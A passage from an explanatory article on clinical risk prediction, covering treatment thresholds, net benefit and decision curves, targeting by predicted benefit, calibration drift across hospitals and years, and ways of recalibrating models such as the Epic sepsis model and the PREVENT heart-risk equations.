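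Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimated B and H for ovarian tumours in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They estimated that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so B is 80 percentage points. Surgery on a benign tumour causes serious complications in about 5% of women, so H is 5. The threshold is therefore 5 / (80 + 5), or about 6%.

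### Thresholds for preventive drugs

Doctors usually know from trials how much a preventive drug lowers risk in relative terms and how often it causes serious side effects. Vickers and colleagues consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a stroke or serious bleed in 1% of patients, and they assume these side effects are as bad as a heart attack. At a risk of 10%, the drug prevents 1 heart attack per 100 patients and causes 1 serious side effect, so the treatment threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would fall to 5%.

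Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the general formula:

threshold = risk of serious harm from treatment / relative risk reduction

The formula H / (H + B) gives the same treatment threshold. For the second drug, B is the net benefit to a patient who would have had a heart attack, 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. H is the harm to a patient who would not have had one, 0.01. The threshold is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19), or 5%.

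The formula applies to the risk of a future event. If the prediction is instead the probability that a patient has a disease, and only some patients with the disease go on to have the event, the threshold is higher. For example, if half of them have the event, a 5% risk of the event corresponds to a 10% probability of disease, so the second drug is worth giving when the probability of disease exceeds 10%. A doctor who applied the 5% threshold to the probability of disease would treat too many people.

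Published thresholds do not always come from such a calculation. After a first blood clot, many guidelines class a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high, about 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not establish how these figures were calculated. For heart disease, American cardiology bodies lowered the treatment threshold in 2013, and a US government panel then raised it. Wynants and colleagues cite later analyses of harms and benefits that found the current threshold still too low.

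### Why patients with the same risk may choose differently

B and H depend partly on what a patient cares about. Djulbegovic and colleagues add this to the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight. Two patients can both correctly understand that they have an 8% risk of a heart attack, be offered the drug that cuts risk by 20%, and reasonably make different choices. If one thinks a stroke is as bad as a heart attack, the threshold is 5% and the drug is worth taking. If the other thinks a stroke is twice as bad, the threshold doubles to 10% and it makes sense to refuse.

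Vickers and colleagues describe a similar contrast for biopsy. A man with school-age children may want to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, and so accept a biopsy at a low risk. An older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want one only at a higher risk. Because biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, Vickers and colleagues think a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify. They also consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before having a biopsy. For skin cancer, where a biopsy is much safer, a threshold of 2% might be sensible.

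Where waiting lists are long, a needless referral also delays care for people who need it, so H is larger than the harm to the referred patient alone.

A tool that shows only "high risk" applies one preset threshold to everyone. Wynants and colleagues recommend showing the risk itself when there is time to discuss it, but accept that in emergencies, when staff have to act at once, tools can use risk groups tied to recommendations.

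### Cut-offs chosen by a statistic

Developers often choose the threshold that scores best on some statistic in their own data, such as the one that mislabels the fewest patients. Wynants and colleagues found that this threshold was 31% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. The table applies their sensitivity and specificity results and their harm estimates to 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer.

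| Threshold | Cancers missed | Needless operations | Women mislabelled | Deaths or severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 80 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 105 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 143 |

The 31% threshold mislabels 100 fewer women than the 6% threshold, but 25 more women die or become severely ill with it. It looks best only because the rule counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

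Another popular statistic is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing the cut-off with the highest index also sets how many needless treatments count as much as one missed case. If a proportion P of patients have the disease, that number is (1 − P) / P. For a calibrated model, this means treating everyone whose risk is above P.

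In the invented readmission cohort, where 14% of patients return, using the index would mean counting a missed readmission as about six times as bad as a needless phone call. In a hospital where 25% return, it would count as three times as bad, although neither the call nor the readmission has changed. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist whose concern about a missed lung cancer depends on the patient's sex, yet the index implies this because the disease is more common in men. He objects only to using the index by default. When a disease is rare, the index favours catching most cases, which suits screening tests whose only consequence is a visit to a doctor.

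A "best" cut-off taken from data could also change with another sample of patients from the same population, especially if the sample is small.

### Net benefit

Once a threshold is fixed, it can also serve to judge a model. Vickers and Elkin introduced this method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). At a threshold *t*, a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk is *t* or more. Some of them would have had the event (true positives, TP) and some would not (false positives, FP). With *n* patients in total,

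net benefit = TP / *n* − FP / *n* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a business that buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are income, false positives are expenditure, and the odds at the threshold are the exchange rate between them.

Suppose nurses phone patients after discharge, and the hospital thinks it worth making four needless calls to reach one patient who would otherwise return. The threshold is then 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If the model gives each patient in the cohort their true risk, the nurses phone the 200 patients at 30%, of whom 60 would return and 140 would not. The net benefit is 0.06 − 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is equivalent to reaching 25 returning patients per 1,000 with no needless calls.

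Without a model, the hospital could phone nobody or everyone. Phoning nobody has a net benefit of 0. If the hospital phoned everyone, it would reach all 140 patients who return but make 860 needless calls, for a net benefit of 0.14 − 0.86 × 0.25 = −0.075. The calibrated model has a higher net benefit than either policy.

The model that doubles every risk predicts 20% and 60%. Every patient is at or above the threshold, so the nurses phone everyone and the net benefit is −0.075. The hospital would do better with no model, although the doubled risks have the same AUC as the true ones. A model that halved every risk would predict 5% and 15%. The nurses would phone nobody, and the hospital would lose the net benefit of 0.025 it could have had.

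Net benefit can also be expressed as needless treatments avoided, which is easier to grasp when the usual policy is to treat everyone. The calibrated model's net benefit is 0.1 higher than that of phoning everyone. Dividing by the odds of 0.25 gives 0.4, or a net 40 fewer needless calls per 100 patients. The nurses skip 800 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 720 would not have returned and 80 would. Missing one patient who would have returned counts as much as making four needless calls, so the 80 missed patients offset 320 of the 720 calls avoided, leaving 400.

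### Reading a decision curve

Reasonable people choose different thresholds, so researchers calculate net benefit over a range of them and plot it as a decision curve, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. One line shows the net benefit of using the model, another shows that of treating everyone, and a third, always at zero, shows that of treating no one. The table gives some points on the curves for the readmission cohort.

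| Threshold | Phone no one | Phone everyone | Calibrated model | Model that doubles every risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 15% | 0 | −0.012 | 0.035 | −0.012 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.075 | 0.025 | −0.075 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.147 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.433 | 0 | −0.033 |

At a 5% threshold, a call is so small a burden compared with a readmission that the nurses should phone everyone, and neither model improves on that policy. The net benefit of phoning everyone falls as the threshold rises and crosses zero at 14%, the overall readmission rate. The calibrated model is better than phoning everyone or phoning no one at thresholds between 10% and 30%, because only in that range would the nurses phone one of the two groups of patients and not the other.

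The last column shows when miscalibration leads to worse decisions. At a 25% threshold, the doubled risks lead to the same calls as the true risks. At 15% and 20%, the nurses phone 800 low-risk patients because of the error, and at 40% they phone 200 patients whose true risk is only 30%. Real studies have found similar failures. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and had a lower net benefit than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk.

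Readers should decide which thresholds are reasonable before looking at the curve, and then check whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. The curve can't show which thresholds are reasonable because it contains no information about how bad a missed case or a needless treatment is. A common mistake is to see that a model does best between 30% and 40% and conclude that patients should be treated when their risk exceeds 30% to 40%. Net benefit also leaves out the burden of using the model. A small gain may not justify an invasive test, so researchers can subtract a penalty for the test from the model's net benefit.

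### High risk is not the same as high benefit

The main objection to this approach is that predicted risk may be a poor guide to who gains from treatment. Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, as if treatment equally helped every patient who would have the event. The radiotherapy model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example failed for this reason.

Treating by risk works when a treatment lowers every patient's risk by the same proportion, which Djulbegovic and colleagues assume is true of most medical interventions. If a call cut every patient's risk by a fifth, 200 calls to high-risk patients would prevent 12 readmissions, and 200 calls to low-risk patients would prevent 4. But a call might instead halve the risk of low-risk patients, who may only need a reminder about their pills, and cut the risk of high-risk patients by a tenth because they are too ill for a call to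 help much. The same 200 calls would then prevent 10 readmissions among low-risk patients and 6 among high-risk patients. A clinician could not learn this from the predicted risks, however well calibrated they were.

Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, call algorithms that target treatment in this way "blunt instruments", because developers often build and deploy them without fully accounting for cause and effect. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, tested their own readmission model at a hospital in Taiwan and caution that ranking patients by risk does not identify those whom a specific intervention will help.

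### Trials of care for high-risk patients

Several trials have tested extra care for patients at high predicted risk of returning to hospital. In *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, Donzé, John and colleagues (2023) randomised 1,386 patients with a high score on a simplified version of the HOSPITAL tool at four Swiss hospitals. For half of them, nurses checked medicines for discrepancies, spent 15 minutes teaching the patient about their main diseases, planned a visit to the family doctor and phoned about 3 and 14 days after discharge.

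Within 30 days, 21% of these patients had died or made an unplanned return to hospital, compared with 19% of those who had usual care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.5 percentage points lower with extra care to 5.9 points higher. The researchers had hoped for a reduction of a quarter, or almost 5 points, so the trial is good evidence against an effect of that size. More patients died with extra care (32 compared with 18), but the difference disappeared when the researchers left out nursing home residents, and they doubt that the extra care caused the difference.

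*Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, a trial in Singapore, enrolled 840 people with at least two unplanned readmissions in the previous 90 days and a high LACE score. Follow-up by a multidisciplinary team and an early clinic visit did not significantly reduce readmissions, although patients were more satisfied. Donzé and colleagues cite a third trial, of a "virtual ward" for patients with high LACE scores, which also found no benefit.

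Other trials have been more encouraging. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a systematic review, covers programmes that help patients find their way between services, including some for people at high risk of readmission. Three randomised trials found fewer readmissions within 30 days or a trend in that direction, but the reviewers had some concerns about bias in all three. One of these trials found a 63% lower rate, with an interval from 2% to 86%. Another trial, which the reviewers judged to be at low risk of bias, found no important difference, with readmission rates of 10% and 9%.

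The disappointing results fit the objection that these programmes chose the wrong patients, but they don't prove it, because the care may not prevent readmissions in anyone. Donzé and colleagues cite another trial of similar care in lower-risk patients, which found fewer adverse events after discharge but no change in readmissions. A trial that enrols only high-risk patients cannot show whether lower-risk patients would have benefited more.

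### Choosing patients by predicted benefit

An alternative is to predict who will respond to a programme, which *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* calls "impactability modeling". *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches among 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State, all on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Care teams offered help with medicines, appointments, food and housing. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. The other switched to the order of predicted benefit, meaning how much a machine learning model expected the programme to reduce each patient's visits and stays.

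The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Ranking by risk favoured people with many chronic conditions and frequent past visits, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, missed medication, refused prescriptions or recent money troubles, such as losing a reliable supply of food. After clinics switched to ranking by benefit, they had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the roughly 187.5 the researchers would have expected without the switch.

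A reduction of half is remarkably large, and there are reasons to doubt it. Clinics switched according to how ready they were, not at random. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 31% of patients took up the programme, and they had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months. Spread over all patients, that comes to about 64, so unless participants were enrolled for much longer than the rest, close to a third of the reduction occurred among people who never took part. The study does show that choosing patients by benefit is feasible and changes who gets help, but a randomised trial is needed to show how much it improves their health.

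### Predicting risk under each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk both with and without the treatment, so that the doctor can compare the difference between the two risks with the treatment's harm. If a drug lowers a patient's risk by 2 percentage points and causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth taking whether the patient's risk without it is 5% or 50%. Vickers and colleagues note that researchers can draw decision curves for such models too.

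A simpler version takes the risk without treatment from an ordinary model and multiplies it by the relative reduction found in trials. This is the calculation behind the threshold for preventive drugs. The model must be built on untreated patients, because otherwise the predicted risk already includes some of the effect of treatment. The calculation also assumes that the relative reduction is the same for everyone.

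Dropping that assumption takes much more data. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so researchers can check a model's predicted benefit only in groups, ideally in a randomised trial. If the model predicts that treatment will lower a group's risk by 5 percentage points, the event rate should be 5 points lower in the patients who got the treatment than in those who did not. About 320 patients are enough to estimate a 30% risk to within 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%, a trial needs about 2,500 patients of each type whose benefit it tests.

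## Why does calibration fail in new hospitals and later years, and how is it repaired?

A decision threshold is useful only if the predicted risks are right for the patients a doctor is treating now. Developers usually test a model on patients much like the ones they used to build it. In other hospitals and later years, the model's calibration often fails, even where it still ranks patients well. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a model for treatment-resistant thyroid cancer kept an AUC near 0.90 at a second hospital, but only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 the model predicted.

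The size of the error is also hard to foresee. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a model for death in hospital from covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. For a new hospital, the expected range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur there, or only about half as many.

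### Causes of miscalibration

Some models are miscalibrated from the start because developers built them on too few patients. Suppose 20 of those patients took a drug that has no effect on readmission, and 14% of patients like them are readmitted. There is about a one in seven chance that 5 or more of the 20 will be readmitted, and the model will then treat the drug as a sign of high risk. A model with many predictors picks up many such chance patterns, so its high predictions are too high for new patients and its low ones too low. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it usually produces a calibration slope below 1.

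*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that was probably miscalibrated in later patients. Its developers built it on 928 patients and tested it on 152 later ones, who had a similar rate of thirst and similar values of all six predictors. The AUC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, which means the predictions were too extreme. Overfitting could explain that, but it does not usually make predictions too high on average, and these were also too high.

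Even a model built on many patients can be miscalibrated where the outcome is rarer or more common than in its training data. Medium-to-giant aneurysms affected 2.4% of children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, according to *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. If the predictors don't account for that difference, a model calibrated in one city will be off by a factor of about four in the other.

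Hospitals also differ in how staff record the predictors. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. Clinicians who asked more thoroughly recorded more use, and clinicians disagreed about what counted, so the same woman could get different predicted risks from two doctors. A model built on careless records can also become less accurate when staff start to measure properly.

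Calibration can also fail because care changes. EuroSCORE, a model for death in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 the predicted average had risen to 7.6% because patients were older and sicker, but only 2.8% died. Surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved, while the formula still reflected the older results.

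A model can also look miscalibrated because staff acted on its predictions, as the readmission model did once nurses phoned the patients it had rated high-risk. Staff may also record the predictors more carefully once a model uses them.

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers looked for the cause of a calibration failure. Most of the explanations are plausible inferences that nobody has tested separately.

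| Model predicts | Patients on whom it failed | Error | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium in intensive care | Units in several countries | Too high | Units differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated them |
| Prostate cancer on biopsy | Later North American and European patients | Too low | Doctors took 12 tissue samples instead of 6, and pathologists graded more cancers as serious |
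| Atrial fibrillation | Stroke patients at an academic hospital | Too low | Developers used people in the community, whose risk was lower |
| Death within 30 days of a heart attack | Ordinary patients | Too low | Developers used trial participants, who were younger and had fewer other diseases |
| Dementia | Older people | Low risks too low, high risks too high | The link between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol changes with age |

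### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model for sepsis in 2018. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis.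 Calibration was also poor.

Part of the gap came from a different definition of the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them little new information.

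Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

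| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A score of 30 is therefore above the cut-off in Michigan and Oregon and below it at the other two sites. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. Every site had tuned the model, so the study did not measure how it performs without tuning.

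Local tuning did not make the sepsis model's score a probability either, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained the model's second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They then ran it on 198,494 more visits without showing clinicians the scores. Even at very high scores, no more than half of the patients had sepsis. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points, in a population where 2.9% had sepsis.

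That 2.9% depends on the definition. It was 1.2% under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality and 2.0% under the one used for national surveillance. No score can be calibrated to all three, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can say whether its model is calibrated. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

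### The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT

American cardiology bodies published the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*, the equations replaced a score derived only from white people. In their first test, in 2014, the predictions were accurate for people with a predicted risk below 7.5% but too high for people above it. American guidelines used 7.5% as the boundary of a higher risk category, so the overestimates affected the people for whom doctors were considering a statin.

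The American Heart Association published replacement equations, called PREVENT, in 2023. They leave out race and add kidney function, and the American guideline on high blood pressure adopted them in 2025. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared them with the older equations in 298,276 patients. The two sets ranked patients about equally well, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was close to calibrated in most.

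Doctors who switch from PCE to PREVENT will therefore tell many people that their risk is lower. In *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral*, a Brazilian study, PREVENT moved 29.3% of people to a lower risk category and 0.9% to a higher one. For about a quarter of all participants, predicted risk dropped from above 7.5% to below it.

Whether the lower figure is better depends on what the doctor wants to know. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* separated people who took statins from those who did not. The older equations overestimated risk in the whole group. Among people who took no statins, they came close except at the highest predicted risk, while PREVENT underestimated risk. Treatment therefore explains at least some of the older equations' apparent overestimation.

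Suppose a group has a 10% risk of an event without statins, half of its members take one, and the drug cuts risk by a quarter. Then 8.75% of the group will have an event. That figure is useful for planning hospital services, but a model calibrated to this group will also predict 8.75% for an untreated person, whose decision about starting a statin depends on the 10% risk without the drug.

PREVENT also needs checking abroad. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* followed 79,497 people in China. Men had 35% fewer events than the older equations predicted and 29% more than PREVENT predicted. PREVENT's predictions for women were nearly right.

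### Drift in the veterans' hospitals

Calibration that worsens over time is called drift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The AUCs held steady at about 0.75. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, and every model came to overpredict it. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

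Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery in the same system. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 and applied them to nearly 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one set of models unchanged. For the other set, a program compared predictions with outcomes, detected when calibration got worse, and chose the mildest repair that would improve it. The program recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

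Eight of the 12 repairs were made in 2014, the year after development, and 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A yearly schedule would have led to needless repairs in years with little drift and a late one in 2020. Drift can be abrupt. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, and staff then temporarily switched it off.

The repairs kept the models calibrated, but as a side effect the readmission model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013. This fall in sensitivity is expected when recalibration lowers the predicted risks but the cut-off, here 8.8%, stays the same. A hospital that chose its cut-off by weighing benefits and harms should accept the change, but one that chose it to give a nurse enough patients to call will need a new cut-off.

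### Shifting the intercept and refitting the slope

The simplest repair is to adjust the model's intercept. The model that doubles every risk in the invented cohort has a calibration intercept of −0.99, so the hospital subtracts 0.99 from every patient's log odds. The predicted number of events then matches the observed number, but the predictions are still too spread out, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

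Refitting the slope as well changes two numbers. The hospital fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the old log odds, which gives

new log odds = −1.15 + 0.75 × old log odds

This is called logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling.

| Repair | Prediction for patients at 10% | Prediction for patients at 30% | Returns predicted (140 occur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 280 |
| Intercept shifted | 8.5% | 36% | 140 |
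| Intercept and slope refitted | 10% | 30% | 140 |

Both repairs keep patients in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.63. A model that ranks patients badly needs something else.

The intercept takes the least data to estimate. From 1,000 discharges, a hospital could estimate its readmission rate of 14% to within about 2 percentage points either way, but the slope of 0.75 only to within about 0.2. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own intensive care admissions and checking the result every quarter. The hospital's data team needs only the old predictions and the outcomes, so it can repair a commercial model without seeing the model's formula.

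Shifting a model's intercept can be enough to restore calibration even when many associations between patient characteristics and outcomes have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Polish intensive care registry from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed between the earlier and later years. But the changes partly cancelled out, so the calibration slope stayed near 1 in the later patients and only the intercept changed.

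### Isotonic regression and full refitting

Adjusting the intercept and slope cannot remove a bend in the calibration curve. Isotonic regression can, because it assumes only that risk never falls as the prediction rises. Suppose a model predicts 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for four groups of 100 patients, and 4, 9, 7 and 30 patients in those groups have the event. The event rate falls from 9% to 7% between the middle groups, so isotonic regression merges them and assigns both their combined rate, 8%. The new predictions are 4%, 8%, 8% and 30%.

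With few patients, a flexible recalibration method can fit chance patterns, so it should be tested on patients whose data weren't used to choose it. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) uses models to predict, before laboratory results arrive, which antibiotics will fail. Isotonic regression cut the median calibration error of 24 models from 0.32 to 0.014. But the paper used the same test patients to decide whether to keep each correction and to report the final error, so 0.014 is probably too low.

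*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, advises recalibrating only if the outcome rate differs or the calibration curve is distorted in the same way each time researchers test it. If the distortion changes from test to test, there is no consistent error to correct.

Refitting re-estimates the weight of every predictor, and it is the only one of these repairs that can correct a predictor whose meaning has changed. It also brings back the risk of overfitting. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* repaired one model for complications after lung surgery in three ways. Shifting the intercept left the AUC at about 0.69, as did refitting the slope, which multiplied every weight by 1.34. Full refitting raised the AUC only to 0.70 but changed the weights drastically. In the original model, open chest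 surgery multiplied the odds of complications by 1.6, but after full refitting it multiplied them by 0.4. Surgeons in the new hospital may choose patients for open surgery differently, or the new weight may be due to chance.

Comparisons of the methods favour the simple ones. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every form of regular updating was better than none. Refitting never did better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to match it. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that shifting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when few new outcomes were available and the slope was stable. They also found that routine updates could make predictions less stable.

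Frequent retraining can keep a model calibrated where outcomes arrive quickly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a calibration intercept of 0.03 with weekly retraining and 0.32 with none. Adjusting only the intercept might also have corrected most of that difference.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for two groups

A model can be well calibrated across a whole hospital while overestimating risk for one group and underestimating it for another. Suppose it predicts a 20% risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients, half of whom live alone.

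| Patients | Number | Predicted risk | Returns | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 500 | 20% | 150 | 30% |
| Live with others | 500 | 20% | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for all 1,000 patients, but the half who live alone have a risk above 25% and the other half have a risk below 15%. The errors cancel, so the calibration curve is perfect. If nurses phone patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they will phone nobody, although everyone who lives alone should get a call. With a 15% threshold, they will phone all 1,000, half of them needlessly. Shifting the intercept, refitting the slope and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because each method gives every patient with a 20% prediction the same new prediction.

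Multicalibration is a repair for this problem. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. One common procedure works as follows:

1. List the groups, such as women, people over 75 and people who live alone.
2. Within each group, sort patients into bands of predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each band with the observed frequency.
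3. Where the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, shift the predictions of those patients by the gap.
4. Check all the groups again, since a correction for one can upset another, and stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of patients corrected times the square of the gap. In the example, the two corrections lower it from 0.16 to 0.15. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

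The method needs many patients. Ten groups with five risk bands each require 50 comparisons of predicted and observed risk, and each comparison needs hundreds of patients to be precise. In a small hospital, many of the gaps between predicted and observed risk would be due to chance, and correcting them would make predictions worse. The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list, so the reference class problem remains.

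Recalibrating a model for the whole population can widen the calibration gap between groups. In the VA surgery study, where men had 91% of the operations, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed without any repair. Recalibration helped men more than women, and in later years the gap was larger than in the original model. This doesn't justify leaving the model alone, since its predictions for men had become less accurate, but it is a reason to check calibration by group after each update.

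### Finding the cause first

Researchers who find miscalibration often adjust the model immediately. Swaminathan and colleagues call this "reflexive recalibration" when nobody has asked why the predictions were wrong. They cite studies of the Framingham heart disease score, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men and underestimated it in Indigenous Australians. In each case, researchers changed the formula to fit the new group without discussing why the score was wrong.

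In one published example, Hospital A develops a model to predict the return of cancer after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and adjusts it to fit its own patients. Suppose the miscalibration arises because pathologists at the two hospitals examine tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is the usual one, other hospitals should prefer the adjusted model. If Hospital A's method is the usual one, they should prefer the original. Hospital B should also use the original if it is about to adopt Hospital A's method. The calibration curve is the same in all three situations, so hospitals cannot choose between the models from the curve alone.

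Adjusting the outputs can also hide a data fault. Suppose a software change stops the number of earlier admissions from reaching the readmission model, so that it gives all 1,000 patients in the cohort a 10% risk and predicts 100 returns when 140 occur. Shifting the intercept raises everyone's risk to 14%, which corrects the total, but the model still can't tell patients apart. Once the data feed is fixed, the shifted model predicts 14% and 39% for the two groups, or 189 returns in all. Checking the AUC would have exposed the fault, because the missing data lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50.

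The effect of good treatment is harder to detect because the model is working as intended. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of the patients nurses phone will return, but only 15% do, so an analyst recalibrates it to predict 15%. These patients now fall below the 20% threshold for a call, the calls stop, and 30% of them return. To avoid this, the hospital must estimate patients' risk of returning if nobody phones them, using patients from before the programme began or comparable patients who were not phoned.

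Swaminathan and colleagues also object to the advice to recalibrate for "local needs", because nobody has defined "local". Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate study in each is not feasible. When the cause of a calibration failure is known, a clinic can use it to choose between models without running its own study. For example, research studies of prostate cancer record any family history, while ordinary clinics tend to note only the striking cases, so family history predicts cancer more strongly in clinic records.

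Critics of Swaminathan and colleagues reasonably reply that investigating the cause of miscalibration takes expertise and data that many hospitals lack, and that patients get wrong predictions in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full explanation may be out of reach but think a partial one is still useful, and they do not oppose recalibration itself. Some of the advice they criticise also leaves room to look for a cause, such as the 2019 statement by Van Calster and colleagues that updating "should be considered". A hospital whose model predicts twice as many deaths as occur could reasonably shift the intercept as a stopgap, provided that it records the change, checks the data feed and the treatments given, and keeps the original model so that it can undo the shift.

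## Do language models and patient-record models give calibrated risks?

Developers fit ordinary clinical prediction models to patients with known outcomes. Large language models, such as GPT-5, learn to predict the next word in text, but a doctor can still paste in a patient's details and ask for the risk of sepsis. Other AI systems learn in the same way to predict the next event in a medical record, and can then simulate the rest of the record.

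### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask how likely it is that the patient has sepsis and read the percentage in the reply. The model writes "20%" because that is a likely continuation of the text, and learning to continue text does not ensure that 20 in 100 patients given that estimate have sepsis.

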